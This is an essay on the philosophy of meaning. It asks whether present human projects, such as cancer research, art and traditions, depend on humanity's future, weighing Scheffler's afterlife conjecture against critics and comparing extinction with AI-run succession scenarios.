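# Whether the Meaning of Present Human Projects Depends on Humanity's Continuing History

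## The question and the four futures it compares

People often work toward results they will not live to see. Scientists study problems that will outlast them, and parents pass on a language so that their grandchildren will speak it. Such work seems to get part of its point from the expectation that somebody will carry it on. Philosophers disagree about whether these activities would lose their meaning if humanity had no future and, if they would, what sort of future would be enough to preserve it. They have discussed extinction most, but artificial intelligence adds cases in which civilization continues after human beings disappear, or with human beings who no longer run it.

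Suppose a researcher in her late fifties studies a cancer that nobody can yet treat. She thinks a cure is at least forty years away and expects to die before it comes, but on most days this does not bother her. Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses cancer research as a recurring example in *The Afterlife*, his lectures at Berkeley on why the future of humanity matters to people now. He notes that success may be far off, and that the work is valuable mainly because it would spare large numbers of people illness and death over a long period. Neither feature requires the researcher to be alive. Scheffler is not surprised that people lose interest in a goal once they know they cannot reach it, but he finds it more surprising that they so happily pursue goals they expect others to reach after they have died.

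So she is relying on later researchers to pick up her results, throw out the wrong ones and build on the rest, whether or not she is alive to see it. She is also relying on laboratories and archives to last and on there still being patients. Socolow (2013), a physicist who responded to Scheffler at Princeton, described cumulative learning as the underlying strategy of natural science, and said that the field treats a clever student "like the heir to a kingdom". These assumptions normally hold together, and she has never had a reason to consider them separately, but some could hold while others fail. Machines might finish her work without any human researcher understanding how, or the work might go on in a world that has no patients.

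Her research is a project, meaning an activity that a person treats as worth pursuing over time. Raising a child and keeping a language alive are also projects. The meaning of a project is whatever makes it worth doing apart from what the person gets out of it. This is different from pleasure, since she might enjoy a crossword as much as an afternoon at the microscope. It is also different from the project's usefulness to her, since she could earn a salary and a reputation for years in a field that was making no progress.

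Scheffler's account of valuing helps identify what remains when pleasure and usefulness are set aside. A person who values her work believes that it is valuable, but she also feels hope and frustration over it, thinks those feelings are deserved, and treats facts about the work as reasons to act. The work could come to matter less to her while she still had her salary. Her reasons for going to the laboratory would then seem weaker, good results would excite her less, and she would begin to doubt that the work was worthwhile.

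### Four futures

In all four futures being compared, everyone now alive must live out a normal lifespan, and any change must come without violence. Otherwise, horror at the killing would overwhelm every other reaction. Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes between going extinct, a process that may be terrible, and being extinct, the condition that follows. The condition is what matters for the researcher's question.

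In one future, humans continue to direct their own history. Later generations govern themselves, quarrel and do research, perhaps with AI systems as tools. The people who inherit the researcher's work decide what to do with it, and may abandon it.

Another future is extinction, in which all human beings die and leave no successors of any kind. Her data may survive for a while on drives, but nobody is left to read it, to be cured, or to care that the question was still open.

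Replacement is a future in which AI systems direct civilization and no human beings remain. Science may continue, possibly faster than before. An artificial successor may extend her findings or even keep a record of who made them, but no humans are left who could get the disease.

In sidelined survival, humans live on, perhaps in great comfort, but have no real say in where civilization goes. AI systems find the cure and patients receive it. Human researchers may still work in laboratories, but nothing important depends on their work.

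Replacement and sidelined survival are the two forms of AI-run succession, in which AI systems take over the direction of civilization from humans. Writers on AI risk don't all use these categories, and they differ most in how they use "extinction". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, which makes replacement a kind of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Torres quotes, has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, an AI system that took our place would be part of humanity, so replacement would not be extinction. Torres warns that two people can agree that humanity must avoid extinction while one works to bring about what the other dreads. Using "extinction" only for the case with no successors at least avoids settling the question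 by definition.

Disempowerment is the usual term for what happens to people under sidelined survival. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as permanent when humanity has lost both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it, and they note that this could happen amid material prosperity. Handing tasks to machines is delegation, not disempowerment, as long as people can still reverse a decision or replace the system that makes it.

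Human authorship is harder to define. It means that the decisions and achievements that shape human history come from people's own choices and work. It has never meant complete control, since every generation inherits most of its world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) captures part of the idea by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition is meant to apply to individuals and groups as well as to humanity as a whole, and the paper distinguishes whoever sets the goals from the system they use to reach them. By that standard, people who chose every goal and left AI systems to do all the work could still be in control. It is less clear whether they would still be authors, because they would have made the decisions but the AI systems would have produced all the achievements.

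Most individuals today have almost no influence over where civilization is heading, and nobody supposes that this alone makes their projects meaningless. Sidelined survival must therefore mean that human beings lack such influence even when they act together. A world in which a few hundred people direct the AI systems and everyone else lives comfortably is a borderline case between sidelined survival and continued human authorship.

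### Whether a future matters, and which future

These futures raise two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the meaning of present projects depends on humanity having any future at all, and the second is what that future would have to contain. Someone who answers no to the first question has an answer for all four futures. Extinction or AI-run succession may be dreadful for other reasons, but on this view neither makes the researcher's work today pointless. If the answer is yes, it follows only that extinction would make the work pointless. Whether replacement or sidelined survival would do the same needs a separate argument.

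Scheffler is the best-known defender of the claim that present meaning depends on a future (the dependence claim). He uses "afterlife" in a non-religious sense to mean the continued life of other people after one's own death (other writers say "collective afterlife"), and he argues from imagined cases in which there is no such afterlife. He does not extend the claim to everything. He thinks relief from severe pain would matter just as much to people with no successors, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance. Harry Frankfurt, one of the commentators on Scheffler's lectures, disagrees and thinks much of what people care about would remain worth caring about even if humanity were soon to end.

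Part of that disagreement depends on Scheffler's own distinction between activities losing their value and people ceasing to believe in it. His afterlife conjecture is a prediction that people who knew humanity was about to end would stop believing in the value of many of their activities. Scheffler allows that these people could be mistaken, more readily about scholarship than about cancer research, where it is hard to see what value would be left.

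The dependence claim is also separate from the claim that extinction would be bad. Torres defends, with some qualifications, the view that extinction is bad only to the extent that dying out involves suffering and early death. A person can hold that view and still expect the last generation to become discouraged. Torres thinks that knowing that extinction is coming could bring hopelessness and despair, and counts these among the harms of dying out.

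The simplest answer to what the future must contain is human beings, and Scheffler leans towards it. In a footnote he imagines a new species of nonhuman persons appearing just as humanity disappears. He grants that this might be some consolation, but doubts that it would seem as good to people as the survival of their own kind, partly because he doubts it would give them a "personalized relation to the future". By this he means seeing the future as a social world in which one would still have a place.

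Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in a passage that Torres quotes, use "human" more broadly, to include any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. They were defining the term for a different debate, about the value of the far future, so they hold this answer only by extension. Scheffler mentions, but does not adopt, a related version that requires successors who share our values. On that version, human survival would not be necessary, and it would not be sufficient either if our human descendants had alien values.

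Perhaps also only the results of a project need to last. Few people would say this of raising a child, but it has some appeal for science. Jonathan Schell (1982) comes close to this view, though only about science, in *The Fate of the Earth*, his book on nuclear war. He observes that scientists can rediscover a lost finding because the subject matter and method of science are open to all capable minds, whereas nobody has ever independently rewritten a lost poem.

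The final answer is that human beings must survive and also continue to direct their own history. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest something like this when they list permanent disempowerment beside extinction as an existential endpoint. But they are writing about catastrophe, and a future loss can be catastrophic without changing the worth of what a cancer researcher did this morning.

### Schell, Arendt and the common world

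The worry long predates the debate about AI. Torres finds the despair of the last generations in Mary Shelley's early nineteenth-century novel *The Last Man*, and names Schell among the writers who took up the theme before Scheffler. Schell wanted to show that extinction differs in kind from a very large number of deaths, so he imagined a substance that sterilized everyone on earth and did no other harm. Nobody would die early, but the species would still end. Drawing on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, he argued that such an event destroys what people hold in common. Her book *The Human Condition* (1958) contrasts a private realm of thoughts, passions and pleasures, which ends with each person's death, with a "common world" that people enter at birth and leave behind when they die. Schell counted institutions, cities, art and science as parts of this common world. *Nuclear weapons,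 extinction, and the Anthropocene* (Van Munster and Sylvest, 2021) shows that he also built on her idea of natality, the human capacity for new beginnings. This led to his formula, "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth." The paper also reports that Arendt answered "You do it!" when Schell asked her in the early 1970s why her work left out nuclear war.

Schell concluded that a threat to the unborn damages marriage, politics, scholarship and art now, before any bomb falls, because they all take place in a common world that people share with the unborn. Artists, who already feared that posterity would find their work wanting, now also had to fear that there would be no posterity. His evidence that the damage had already begun is thin. He pointed to the fashion for artistic "happenings" that leave no lasting work behind, and to people drifting apart from one another, but both could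 easily have had other causes. He conceded that no one can prove that the peril alters how people live. He also took the common world to be an exclusively human achievement. Writing about nuclear war in 1982, he briefly considered whether some gifted new animal might one day study our ruins, but judged from the record of evolution that human beings would probably have no such heirs.

AI has made the question of what the future must contain a practical one. Chin and colleagues describe loss of control as a prominent concern among academics, governments and the leading AI companies, several of which now address it in their safety policies. They argue that people can lose some control to AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki add that disempowerment could build up through ordinary delegation and institutional dependence, without an initial disaster. They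 caution that many of the scenarios rest on capabilities not yet demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise. Still, the delegation itself consists of ordinary decisions, such as whether a laboratory hands its next line of research to an AI system.

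## The case that present projects depend on humanity's future

Scheffler's argument starts from his account of valuing as a mixture of belief, emotion and readiness to act. The cancer researcher may believe that malaria research is as valuable as her own without feeling strongly about it or being ready to act on that belief. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Scheffler's 2025 book *One Life to Lead* in the London Review of Books, highlights a later version of the same point, that people can recognise the value of many things but can't value them all, because valuing something takes a kind of attachment to it.

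People also normally want what they value to last. Scheffler thinks the link between valuing a thing and wanting to preserve it is close to a conceptual one, and he calls this the conservative side of valuing. It makes death a problem even for someone who isn't afraid of it, because she will no longer be there to look after what she values. She can write a will, train a student or join a group that shares her values, but she can only hope that others will preserve it after she dies.

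The things a person values can stop mattering to her while she is still alive. Scheffler asks how much this would happen if she learned that no one would live after her.

### Two imagined endings

He asks his listeners to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He admits that the story leaves out details, such as how they found out and whether anybody else knows. He also concedes that guesses about how one would react are unreliable and unverifiable. His "we" covers only himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, and in the first instance people who, like him, do not expect to survive their own deaths.

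Even so, few people seem likely to shrug off the later event because they will be dead by then, so people must care about things other than their own experiences. One could object that their distress about the event is itself an experience they have now. Scheffler replies that they would have nothing to be distressed about unless the event mattered to them.

Most people would also be dismayed by the prospect of the earth's end without first adding up the consequences. It would stop all torture and oppression along with all love and creativity, so it isn't instantly obvious whether the total would be good or bad. Scheffler takes this reaction as a sign that people don't care only about getting the best total outcome. This inference is shakier, since they might be assuming the answer they expect the sum to give. He raises that possibility in a note and says he finds it implausible, but he doesn't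 argue against it.

The asteroid would also affect which activities people continued. In a newspaper version of the argument, *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, Scheffler considers not only the cancer researcher but also an engineer who makes bridges safer in earthquakes, an activist trying to reform political institutions, and a carpenter who cares about building things to last. Couples might decide against having children who would outlive them by at most a month. People seem most likely to keep seeking comfort and pleasure, although Scheffler notes in the lectures that it is not obvious what they would find comforting then.

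All these people already know that they will die, and this doesn't stop them from pursuing their projects. Scheffler concludes from this comparison that, in some respects, people care more about others outliving them than about staying alive themselves.

The asteroid would kill everyone's surviving children and friends, and horror at that might account for the whole reaction. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), which is set in 2021. In the novel, human beings have become infertile, no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years, and the last generation is growing old.

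The infertility scenario removes the sudden, violent and early deaths. Everyone alive can live out a normal lifespan, and there is nobody in particular to grieve for, because the missing people never exist. If people would still be appalled, fear for their own loved ones can't be the full explanation. But the scenario does not completely isolate the loss of humanity. Nations and traditions would also die out, so a person who cared only about her own people's future would be as distressed as one who cared about humanity. The planet also survives, which changes some projects, as Roman Altshuler, a philosopher who accepts much of Scheffler's argument, points out in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*. Protecting the African rhino from human beings is pointless if an asteroid is about to kill the rhinos too, but in an infertile world the same work might become more urgent, with a clear end in sight.

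James imagines a general collapse of interest in life. The government in her novel promises people freedom from boredom, among other things, but struggles to keep that promise. Even sex has lost its appeal, so the government opens national pornography shops to keep people having sex in case fertility returns. Theo Faron, the narrator and an Oxford don, goes on with books, music, food and wine, but pleasure now comes rarely and he can hardly tell it from pain. Those who escape the gloom are too unimaginative or egotistical to feel it.

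Scheffler acknowledges that a novel is weak evidence about how people would behave. In his view, James's guesses have no special authority beyond that of someone who has thought hard about the subject and wants readers to believe her. He asks whether her picture seems plausible, and he thinks it does. His newspaper version is milder than hers. In it, music and family meals might be less fulfilling and have some sadness in them, but people would still take what pleasure they could.

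### Which projects would suffer

Scheffler finds four kinds of project that an approaching end would threaten, each for its own reason.

Without future people, goal-directed projects such as cancer research and earthquake safety would either never achieve their results or benefit hardly anyone. The same would be true of much political activism and institution-building.

Other projects need an audience. Composers and historians may have no practical aim, but they usually imagine someone hearing or reading their work, and Scheffler thinks the work's perceived success tacitly depends on having such an audience. Critics reply that making a fine painting might satisfy the painter even if few people would ever see it. In response, Altshuler distinguishes the value of a thing from the value of producing it. Someone might still believe that philosophy is valuable in itself but be unable to make himself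 write any. Altshuler imagines the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stranded on an island with writing materials, knowing that the island will sink soon after his death, before anyone finds it. He doubts that Frankfurt would spend his time writing a reply to Scheffler. Most art and scholarship is hard work, and Altshuler expects people to lose the motive for hard work first.

But the island example shows at most that people want some audience, and a last generation would have one for decades. Altshuler suggests that a maker needs approval to last, because otherwise she can't tell whether her work is good or only fashionable. That seems right about some ambitious work, but less true of a song written for a friend's wedding. Altshuler himself says that these are not matters of certainty, and he allows that a few people may have such a strong urge to express themselves that they would carry on regardless.

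Value-sustaining projects are partly meant to keep something going. People who take part in a tradition usually want it to outlive them, and if they learn that humanity is about to end, they know it won't. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, gives rabbinical study, stamp collecting and Cajun cooking as examples. He thinks people often take up such practices for fun and come to care about their continuation only as their commitment deepens. If so, news of the end would hurt a veteran brewer more than a beginner.

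Group-sustaining projects aim at the survival and flourishing of a particular people, nation or community. The categories overlap, since a person who teaches children an endangered language keeps up a practice and also helps a community last. Humanity's survival might not be enough for this teacher if her own community disappeared.

Scheffler then extends the argument, more tentatively, to activities that seem to contain their own reward and contribute nothing to any longer undertaking, such as reading *The Catcher in the Rye*, trying to understand quantum mechanics or eating an excellent meal. People ordinarily count these as parts of a good life, which means they have some idea of a human life as a whole and of where such pleasures fit in it. He suggests that this idea may rest on an unstated assumption that each life has a place in a chain of generations. Without later generations, people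 couldn't take it for granted that the meal or the novel would have the same significance, and they might not even know what a good life would consist of.

The argument is least secure in its claim that even ordinary pleasures, such as lunch, depend on humanity's future. It is easy to see why cancer research would lose its point without that future, but much harder to see why lunch would lose its value. A depressed person enjoys lunch less because of her mood, which does not show that the value of lunch depended on future generations. Scheffler says only that the idea is "not implausible", and he expects people's reactions to vary more than they would over the four kinds of project.

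Scheffler's argument relies only on the afterlife conjecture, which claims that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many sorts of activities, see less reason to pursue them and become detached from them. He says he finds the conjecture plausible, then assumes it is true and asks what would follow.

### From losing confidence to losing value

Many conditions must be met for anything to matter to anyone. People need oxygen to be alive at all, and a shortage of some mineral in the diet might conceivably leave them unable to see the point of what they do. Nobody would conclude that the mineral matters more to them than their own survival, so why conclude that about the existence of future people?

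Scheffler gives two differences between depending on humanity's survival and depending on a mineral in the diet. People care about the continuation of human life in its own right, but they don't care about the mineral in that way. They would also treat the approaching end of humanity as a reason why other things mattered less. Suppose the researcher loses interest in her work and a doctor traces this to a lack of the mineral. She will regard it as a symptom, take a supplement and expect her work to look worthwhile again. If she has lost interest because humanity is dying out, she will cite that fact as her justification, which curing her low spirits would not answer.

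The justification might still be bad. Scheffler addresses this by distinguishing three claims about what depends on humanity's future, none of which covers everything people care about.

The attitudinal dependency thesis is that many things would matter less to people if they lost confidence that humanity would go on. The evaluative dependency thesis is that these things are in fact valuable only if humanity does go on. The justificatory dependency thesis is that people are right to attach importance to these things only if humanity goes on.

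A thought experiment about a drug connects the three. The researcher knows about the infertility and has given up on her work when she is offered a drug that will make her believe, falsely, that humanity has a long future. Scheffler expects that, before taking it, she won't think the drug is about to make her research valuable again. She will feel better about the work, but there will still be no patients. If so, she already thinks the value of her work depends on humanity really having a future, and not just on her believing that it does. She accepts the evaluative thesis, even if she has never put it into words.

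He then imagines an all-powerful being who offers to make things matter to people again, either by restoring humanity's future along with a justified belief in it, or by giving them the drug. Most people would not think these equally good. After taking the drug, they would care about their work, but they would be mistaken to care. Anyone who reacts this way seems to accept the justificatory thesis as well.

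Even if every step works, the conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis, because it is a prediction about attitudes. It indirectly supports the claim that people accept the evaluative and justificatory theses, but as Scheffler himself says, it does not show that either thesis is true. People in an infertile world might all stop valuing their activities and be wrong to do so.

Scheffler doubts that people who expected humanity to end soon would be wrong to see less point in cancer research or in efforts to keep a particular community alive. He is less sure about scholarship, and imagines a historian who loses faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history. Perhaps the history is as interesting as ever and the historian is merely demoralised, or perhaps he has discovered that the value of his work always depended on its place in a continuing human history. Scheffler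 is drawn to both answers and calls the second tempting.

He was less guarded in a radio interview, which Central Florida Public Media published as *A Philosopher's Afterlife* (2013). He said that the absence of a collective afterlife "really would diminish the point and value and meaning" of what people do. This is the evaluative thesis, and the conjecture alone does not establish it. The missing step is easy to supply for projects whose value lies in their results, since a cure that reaches no one does no good. For other projects, he needs an independent reason to trust the reactions of people who have just had terrible news.

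### What would still matter

Relief from severe pain is the simplest exception Scheffler allows. Friendship is more complicated. People facing the end together might need their friends more than ever. But friends usually have lives outside the friendship, and they talk about their work and what they look forward to. If both have lost interest in everything else, it is hard to predict what will happen between them.

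The argument itself implies another exception. If losing humanity's future would be such a blow, that future must still matter to people who know it won't come, so its importance to them can't depend on its existing.

His oddest example is playing games for fun. The rules of Monopoly make putting a toy hotel on a square matter a great deal during the game, but not at all afterward. News of humanity's end wouldn't make the move pointless, since it already had no point outside the game. So an activity can be independent of humanity's future because it matters so much, like relieving agony, or because it matters so little, like placing the hotel.

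Even so, people might stop playing games. Scheffler suggests that part of the pleasure of a game is the rest it gives from things that matter, are difficult and may go wrong, so people with nothing important to do would have nothing to rest from. On the other hand, they might play games as a substitute for important activities, as James's characters lavish attention on dolls and pets because there are no babies. The same doubt arises about sidelined survival, where people might have unlimited time for games and little else that needed them.

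### Whether the concern is really for oneself

Scheffler thinks this reveals a limit to human selfishness. People don't see it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will die before very long, but they would see it as one if they learned that no more children would be born. The difference between the two cases is whether strangers who do not yet exist will ever be born. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews saw in the book "a more altruistic construal of the human condition".

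One objection is that the shock comes from having expectations overturned. People grow up knowing that they will die, whereas James's characters grew up expecting humanity to last and then learned otherwise. Scheffler grants that a sudden change would make things worse. But he doubts that children who had always known they were the last generation would be any more confident in the value of their activities. He suspects that they would lack that confidence from the start.

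A more selfish explanation is that people would dread infertility because they dreaded a lonely and helpless old age. The youngest people in an infertile world would grow old with nobody to nurse them, grow their food or supply their electricity. Expecting this, they might do less for their own elders, who might in turn do less for theirs, until every generation was harmed.

Scheffler replies by imagining that programmed robots will keep the last generation comfortable to the end. If people dreaded humanity's end only because they feared a bad old age, they could now face it about as calmly as they face their own deaths, and he finds that incredible. His reply has no more evidence behind it than the conjecture does, but it changes the right variable, since it removes the hardship and keeps humanity's end. The robots are only caregivers, and Scheffler addresses the separate question of whether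 nonhuman persons could count as successors only in a footnote.

Altshuler offers a subtler explanation in terms of self-interest, which the robot example doesn't refute. He accepts the afterlife conjecture but denies that it shows people to care more about future strangers than about their own survival. His first objection is that Scheffler unfairly compares the imminent end of humanity with each person's eventual death. People also know that humanity will end eventually, and that doesn't seem to trouble them much, while learning that they have a few months to live disrupts a great many of their projects.

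Altshuler argues that a fair test would use people who had always been immortal and suddenly became mortal. Their projects might have been on a scale to match, such as sailing around the universe to find out whether it is infinite, or recording the death of every star. Mortality would presumably ruin these projects. Humans experience nothing similar because they have never had such projects. They choose work they can finish or hand on, and Altshuler calls human projects adaptations to mortality. So when a scientist carries on cheerfully despite knowing that she will die, we learn how well her projects fit her situation, but not whether she would rather have survived.

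He makes the same reply to Scheffler's observation that people who stop believing in heaven usually carry on quite well. He thinks that both they and the devout had arranged their lives around a limited lifespan all along.

Altshuler then argues that people care about the collective afterlife because it gives them a measure of survival. People want to leave traces that express who they were. He connects this with Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity, on which a person's continued existence consists in links between mental states, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Death breaks the direct links, but less direct ones remain when somebody remembers the dead person or acts on her advice. Parfit said that seeing this made his own death seem less bad to him. If survival is a matter of degree, as Parfit's theory implies, then a scientist whose ideas shape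 later thought survives a little. A person survives in this way only if somebody takes up the traces she leaves, so the audience has to include future people.

Altshuler calls the resulting circle bootstrapping. People's wish to survive makes humanity's future matter to them, and that future then allows their projects to matter. He finds a forerunner in the political thinker Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1961 that secular people had replaced belief in their own immortality with efforts to secure the immortality of the world they leave behind. Morgenthau was criticizing the optimism of Americans who expected to leave their bunkers after a nuclear war and rebuild.

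Parfit's theory is controversial, and many philosophers would deny that influencing a stranger's thoughts is a way of staying alive. Altshuler replies that the wish could drive people's concern for the future even if the theory were false, although the concern would then be irrational. This reply protects his account of people's motives but somewhat weakens the dependence claim. If projects seem to need a future only because people hope to live on in it, and nobody can, then the attitudinal thesis may be true while the evaluative thesis loses some of its support. Altshuler acknowledges part of this difficulty when he says that a person who recognised the hidden wish and rejected Parfit's theory might find that the future contributed less to the value of her projects.

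It is also unclear how much personal survival the explanation needs. In his later chapter, Altshuler says that future people needn't remember him, and that it is enough if they care about some of the things he cares about. But by that standard, the cancer researcher survives whenever anyone cares about curing cancer. Her wish to live on is then hard to distinguish from the wish Scheffler attributed to her, that somebody will finish the job. Altshuler is accordingly more conciliatory in the later chapter, where he treats concern for oneself and concern for future generations as intertwined and says that which of them is greater is less important.

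In another of Scheffler's thought experiments, he must choose between dying sooner while humanity goes on and living longer as the only human left. He would choose the earlier death without hesitating, but he admits that this isn't altruism, because a life alone would hardly be worth having. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a version in which the person who chooses the longer life has company throughout and humanity ends only when she does. Someone who still gave up the extra years would not be doing it to avoid solitude. But she might be doing it to leave lasting traces, so Altshuler's explanation would fit her as well as Scheffler's.

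The same chapter by Altshuler discusses another explanation, from Simone de Beauvoir, who argued that every human achievement is a starting point that other people may build on or ignore. On her view, anyone who acts hopes that others will freely take up what they have done. She denied that this was selfish, because people's projects determine what is in their interest. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, agrees with Scheffler that people reasonably care about humanity's fate. He reads Scheffler as basing this concern on what people contribute to humanity's later well-being, but he bases it on their attachment to humanity.

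Which successors could take humanity's place depends on which explanation is right. If Metz is right, it is hard to see how anything could replace humanity, since someone attached to a friend doesn't want an equally good substitute. Altshuler's account is less restrictive. He says the future that carries our traces must contain somebody, "though perhaps not necessarily a human one". Surviving animals would be a weak consolation, because they could not respond to anything individual in the lives that had affected theirs. An artificial successor that read the researcher's papers and built on her ideas would not have that limitation.

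## The case that projects keep their worth even if humanity ends

All these explanations assume that people need humanity to have a future. Susan Wolf, a moral philosopher who commented on Scheffler's lectures alongside Frankfurt, thinks they need it less than Scheffler supposes. In her essay "The Significance of Doomsday", she accepts that confidence in humanity's continuation plays an enormous part in how people understand the value of what they do, according to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a reader's notes on the commentaries. She also agrees with Scheffler that people who knew the end was near would be unhappy, but she thinks they could still lead meaningful lives.

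Wolf expects the news that humanity will end to be disorienting at first, but she sees no good reason why people shouldn't recover and go back to making art, learning things and looking after each other. Many artists and scholars hope only to contribute something small to their own generation, and in an infertile world that generation would be around for decades. People would have to rethink some goals, as they do whenever the relevant facts change, but they wouldn't necessarily have to give them up.

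Wolf's case is most persuasive for care and comfort. A nurse who sits with a frightened patient does some good that afternoon, and it would be no less good if there were no people left a century later. Scheffler had already said that relief from severe pain would matter just as much, so he and Wolf disagree mainly about how many other activities this is true of. He worried that friends who had lost interest in everything else might have little left to share, but they would still have plenty if Wolf is right that art and learning would keep their value.

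Care does need somebody to care for. An essay in The Point compares the last generation with the passengers who fought the hijackers of Flight 93 in 2001. Those passengers could tell themselves that other people's lives, including those of future people, still mattered. It raises the question of what, apart from concern for others, could keep people committed to their projects to the end. Concern for one another might be enough for most of the time an infertile generation had left, but the last few survivors would have fewer and fewer people to look after.

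### Things valued for their own sake

Frankfurt's objection is more general than Wolf's. In a passage that Altshuler quotes, Frankfurt says that people would go on caring about whatever they value for its own sake, because its importance to them doesn't depend entirely on the importance of something else. He adds music and friendship to Scheffler's exceptions. He also includes medical research, and thinks people could happily look for a cure that would never benefit any future person. They would lose only the part of the work's value that lay in the future, and he suggests this might be good because they could concentrate on the value the work has in itself.

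That seems too optimistic about medicine. The cancer researcher might still find her work absorbing, as she might a hard chess problem, because it is difficult and takes ingenuity. But she chose to study cancer because people die of it. Frankfurt's point fits music much better, since a person listening to a quartet isn't usually waiting for a later benefit.

Altshuler replied that people can believe an activity is valuable and still have no motive to do it, as Frankfurt might if he were alone on a sinking island. Frankfurt has an answer to this example, because he also imagines people losing their contemporaries and agrees that much of what they care about would then lose its importance. According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that people need others who know of them in some way, whether those others live now or later. If so, being alone on the island takes away something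 essential that infertility would leave in place for most of a lifetime.

Mark Johnston, a philosopher who reviewed Scheffler's book for Boston Review, defends a similar position. He argues that joy in eating, conversation, lovemaking, games, music and the use of one's intellect is a proper response to something already good, and doesn't need later generations to make it legitimate. He thinks a last generation might even feel thankful for all the good that human lives had contained, although horror would mute the feeling. His account of why these activities are good is simpler than Scheffler's, which tentatively appeals to a chain of generations.

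Frankfurt also rejects Scheffler's claim that valuing something, by definition, requires believing that it is valuable. If Frankfurt is right, people could lose confidence in the value of their activities and still value them. He adds that Scheffler's thesis is mainly empirical and rests on guesses that evidence might overturn.

### How people would react and how they should

Wolf finds it hard to separate how people would react from how they ought to. Timmerman separates the two in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*. He finds Scheffler's prediction about people's motives compelling, but thinks that people often shouldn't react that way. He supposes that society doesn't fall apart, because if everyone stopped going to work and the economy collapsed, people would be worse off whether or not their projects needed a future.

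Timmerman calls a project future oriented if it mainly aims to benefit people who don't yet exist, and present oriented if it aims to benefit people who do. He agrees with Scheffler that the end of humanity would undermine future-oriented projects such as cancer research. Scheffler goes further. He thinks even present-oriented work usually belongs to a tradition, and would lose part of its value if nobody could carry that tradition on.

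Timmerman tests this by imagining a sculptor, Alice, carving an elaborate ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through carving it, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still see it and enjoy it as much as she expected. Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to find her work less valuable merely because sculpting will eventually die out, though he allows that reasonable people may disagree.

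The example is well designed because it changes humanity's future without changing how the sculpture is received. But Alice has accepted unusual terms, under which nobody may record or discuss the work. That makes it about as independent of posterity as art can be, and many sculptors would turn the job down for that reason. Scheffler could accept Timmerman's verdict without giving up much, because he claims only that many activities depend on humanity's future.

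Critics can turn the infertility scenario against Scheffler, and he can't easily drop it, because the asteroid example isn't enough without it. Since extinction by infertility is slow, everyone has a full life, and most people have company for nearly all of it. They may come to value different things. Someone who had planned to found a university might teach adults instead, and a scientist might work on a problem she didn't expect anyone to solve, because she thought it a good use of her mind. These people would still value things in the full sense, with the emotions and reasons that Scheffler describes. The last survivors would be lonely, but they would need company, which future generations who never met them couldn't provide.

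This describes a way of living that makes sense and is at least as believable as James's picture of general apathy. It doesn't show that most people would manage it, or that the founder was wrong to give up on the university.

### Whether new projects could make up for the loss

Timmerman mainly argues that people could replace what they had lost. Suppose a young cancer researcher reasonably expects her life to have a total value of *n*, counting both its meaning and her well-being. Universal infertility makes her research worth less than she thought. If she takes up other projects and the total still comes to *n* or more, those projects have compensated for the loss. Timmerman claims that most people could find such projects if they had many years left and about as many people were alive as there are now. The end of humanity then need not be bad for them overall.

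He compares this to a family who study art history for years before a trip to the Louvre, but the museum burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had in the museum. They can reasonably regret the wasted preparation and still recognise that things turned out better for them. It doesn't matter that they could have chosen the better holiday from the start, because they wouldn't have.

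Timmerman gives four reasons to expect that people could compensate in this way. Most people already work mainly to benefit others who are alive. News of the end would also create new work, for instance for therapists and career advisers, and more families might want to adopt. Following Wolf, he suggests that people might feel a new solidarity once they saw that they were all in the same situation. They could also stop making sacrifices for posterity, such as saving fuel, although he admits that this might make their lives more comfortable but not more meaningful.

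Timmerman puts most weight on the good that people could already be doing. By the figures he uses, more than a billion people live in extreme poverty. If the researcher left her laboratory, someone equally capable would probably replace her. If she took a well-paid job and gave much of her pay to effective charities, she might save hundreds of children who would otherwise have died. Timmerman thinks it matters whether a particular person makes a difference, so by that standard fighting poverty may be more valuable than her research even now.

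Some of these replacements would not last. An infertile world would run out of children to adopt within about twenty years, and primary schools would close even sooner. Timmerman includes teachers and paediatricians among the people whose expectations infertility would upset, though their work is for children who are alive at the time. He also grants that there would be fewer compensating projects as the population shrank. Scheffler doubts that people would take up equally meaningful projects, but Timmerman replies that his claim is about what they should do.

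Even if Timmerman is right, he has defended the value of people's lives, not of their original projects. The researcher needs compensation only because her cancer research has lost much of its worth, so his argument is compatible with the dependence claim about that research. His remedy would also work less well under sidelined survival. The last generation of an infertile world could still help the sick and poor, but AI systems might already have met those needs for sidelined people, who might live for centuries without finding work that mattered as much.

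### Other reasons to mourn humanity

Timmerman thinks that people would be right to mourn the end of humanity even if they won't suffer from it and their projects keep their worth or they can find new ones. He imagines that we have strong evidence that intelligent life will appear on a distant planet in 2030 and flourish for hundreds of millions of years. These beings would not share our history or way of life. Then we learn that a black hole will destroy the planet just before any of them exist. This makes nobody on earth worse off, but some regret seems appropriate because the universe will contain much less good than we had reason to expect. Part of our dismay at human extinction could be this kind of regret, which wouldn't depend on anyone's projects.

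People can also have a more personal reason to grieve. Someone may have chosen his job, his home and his partner because he hoped to be a father. If he becomes infertile along with everyone else, his life may still be as good as the one he had planned, but Timmerman thinks he has reason to grieve because hoping to be a father was central to who he is.

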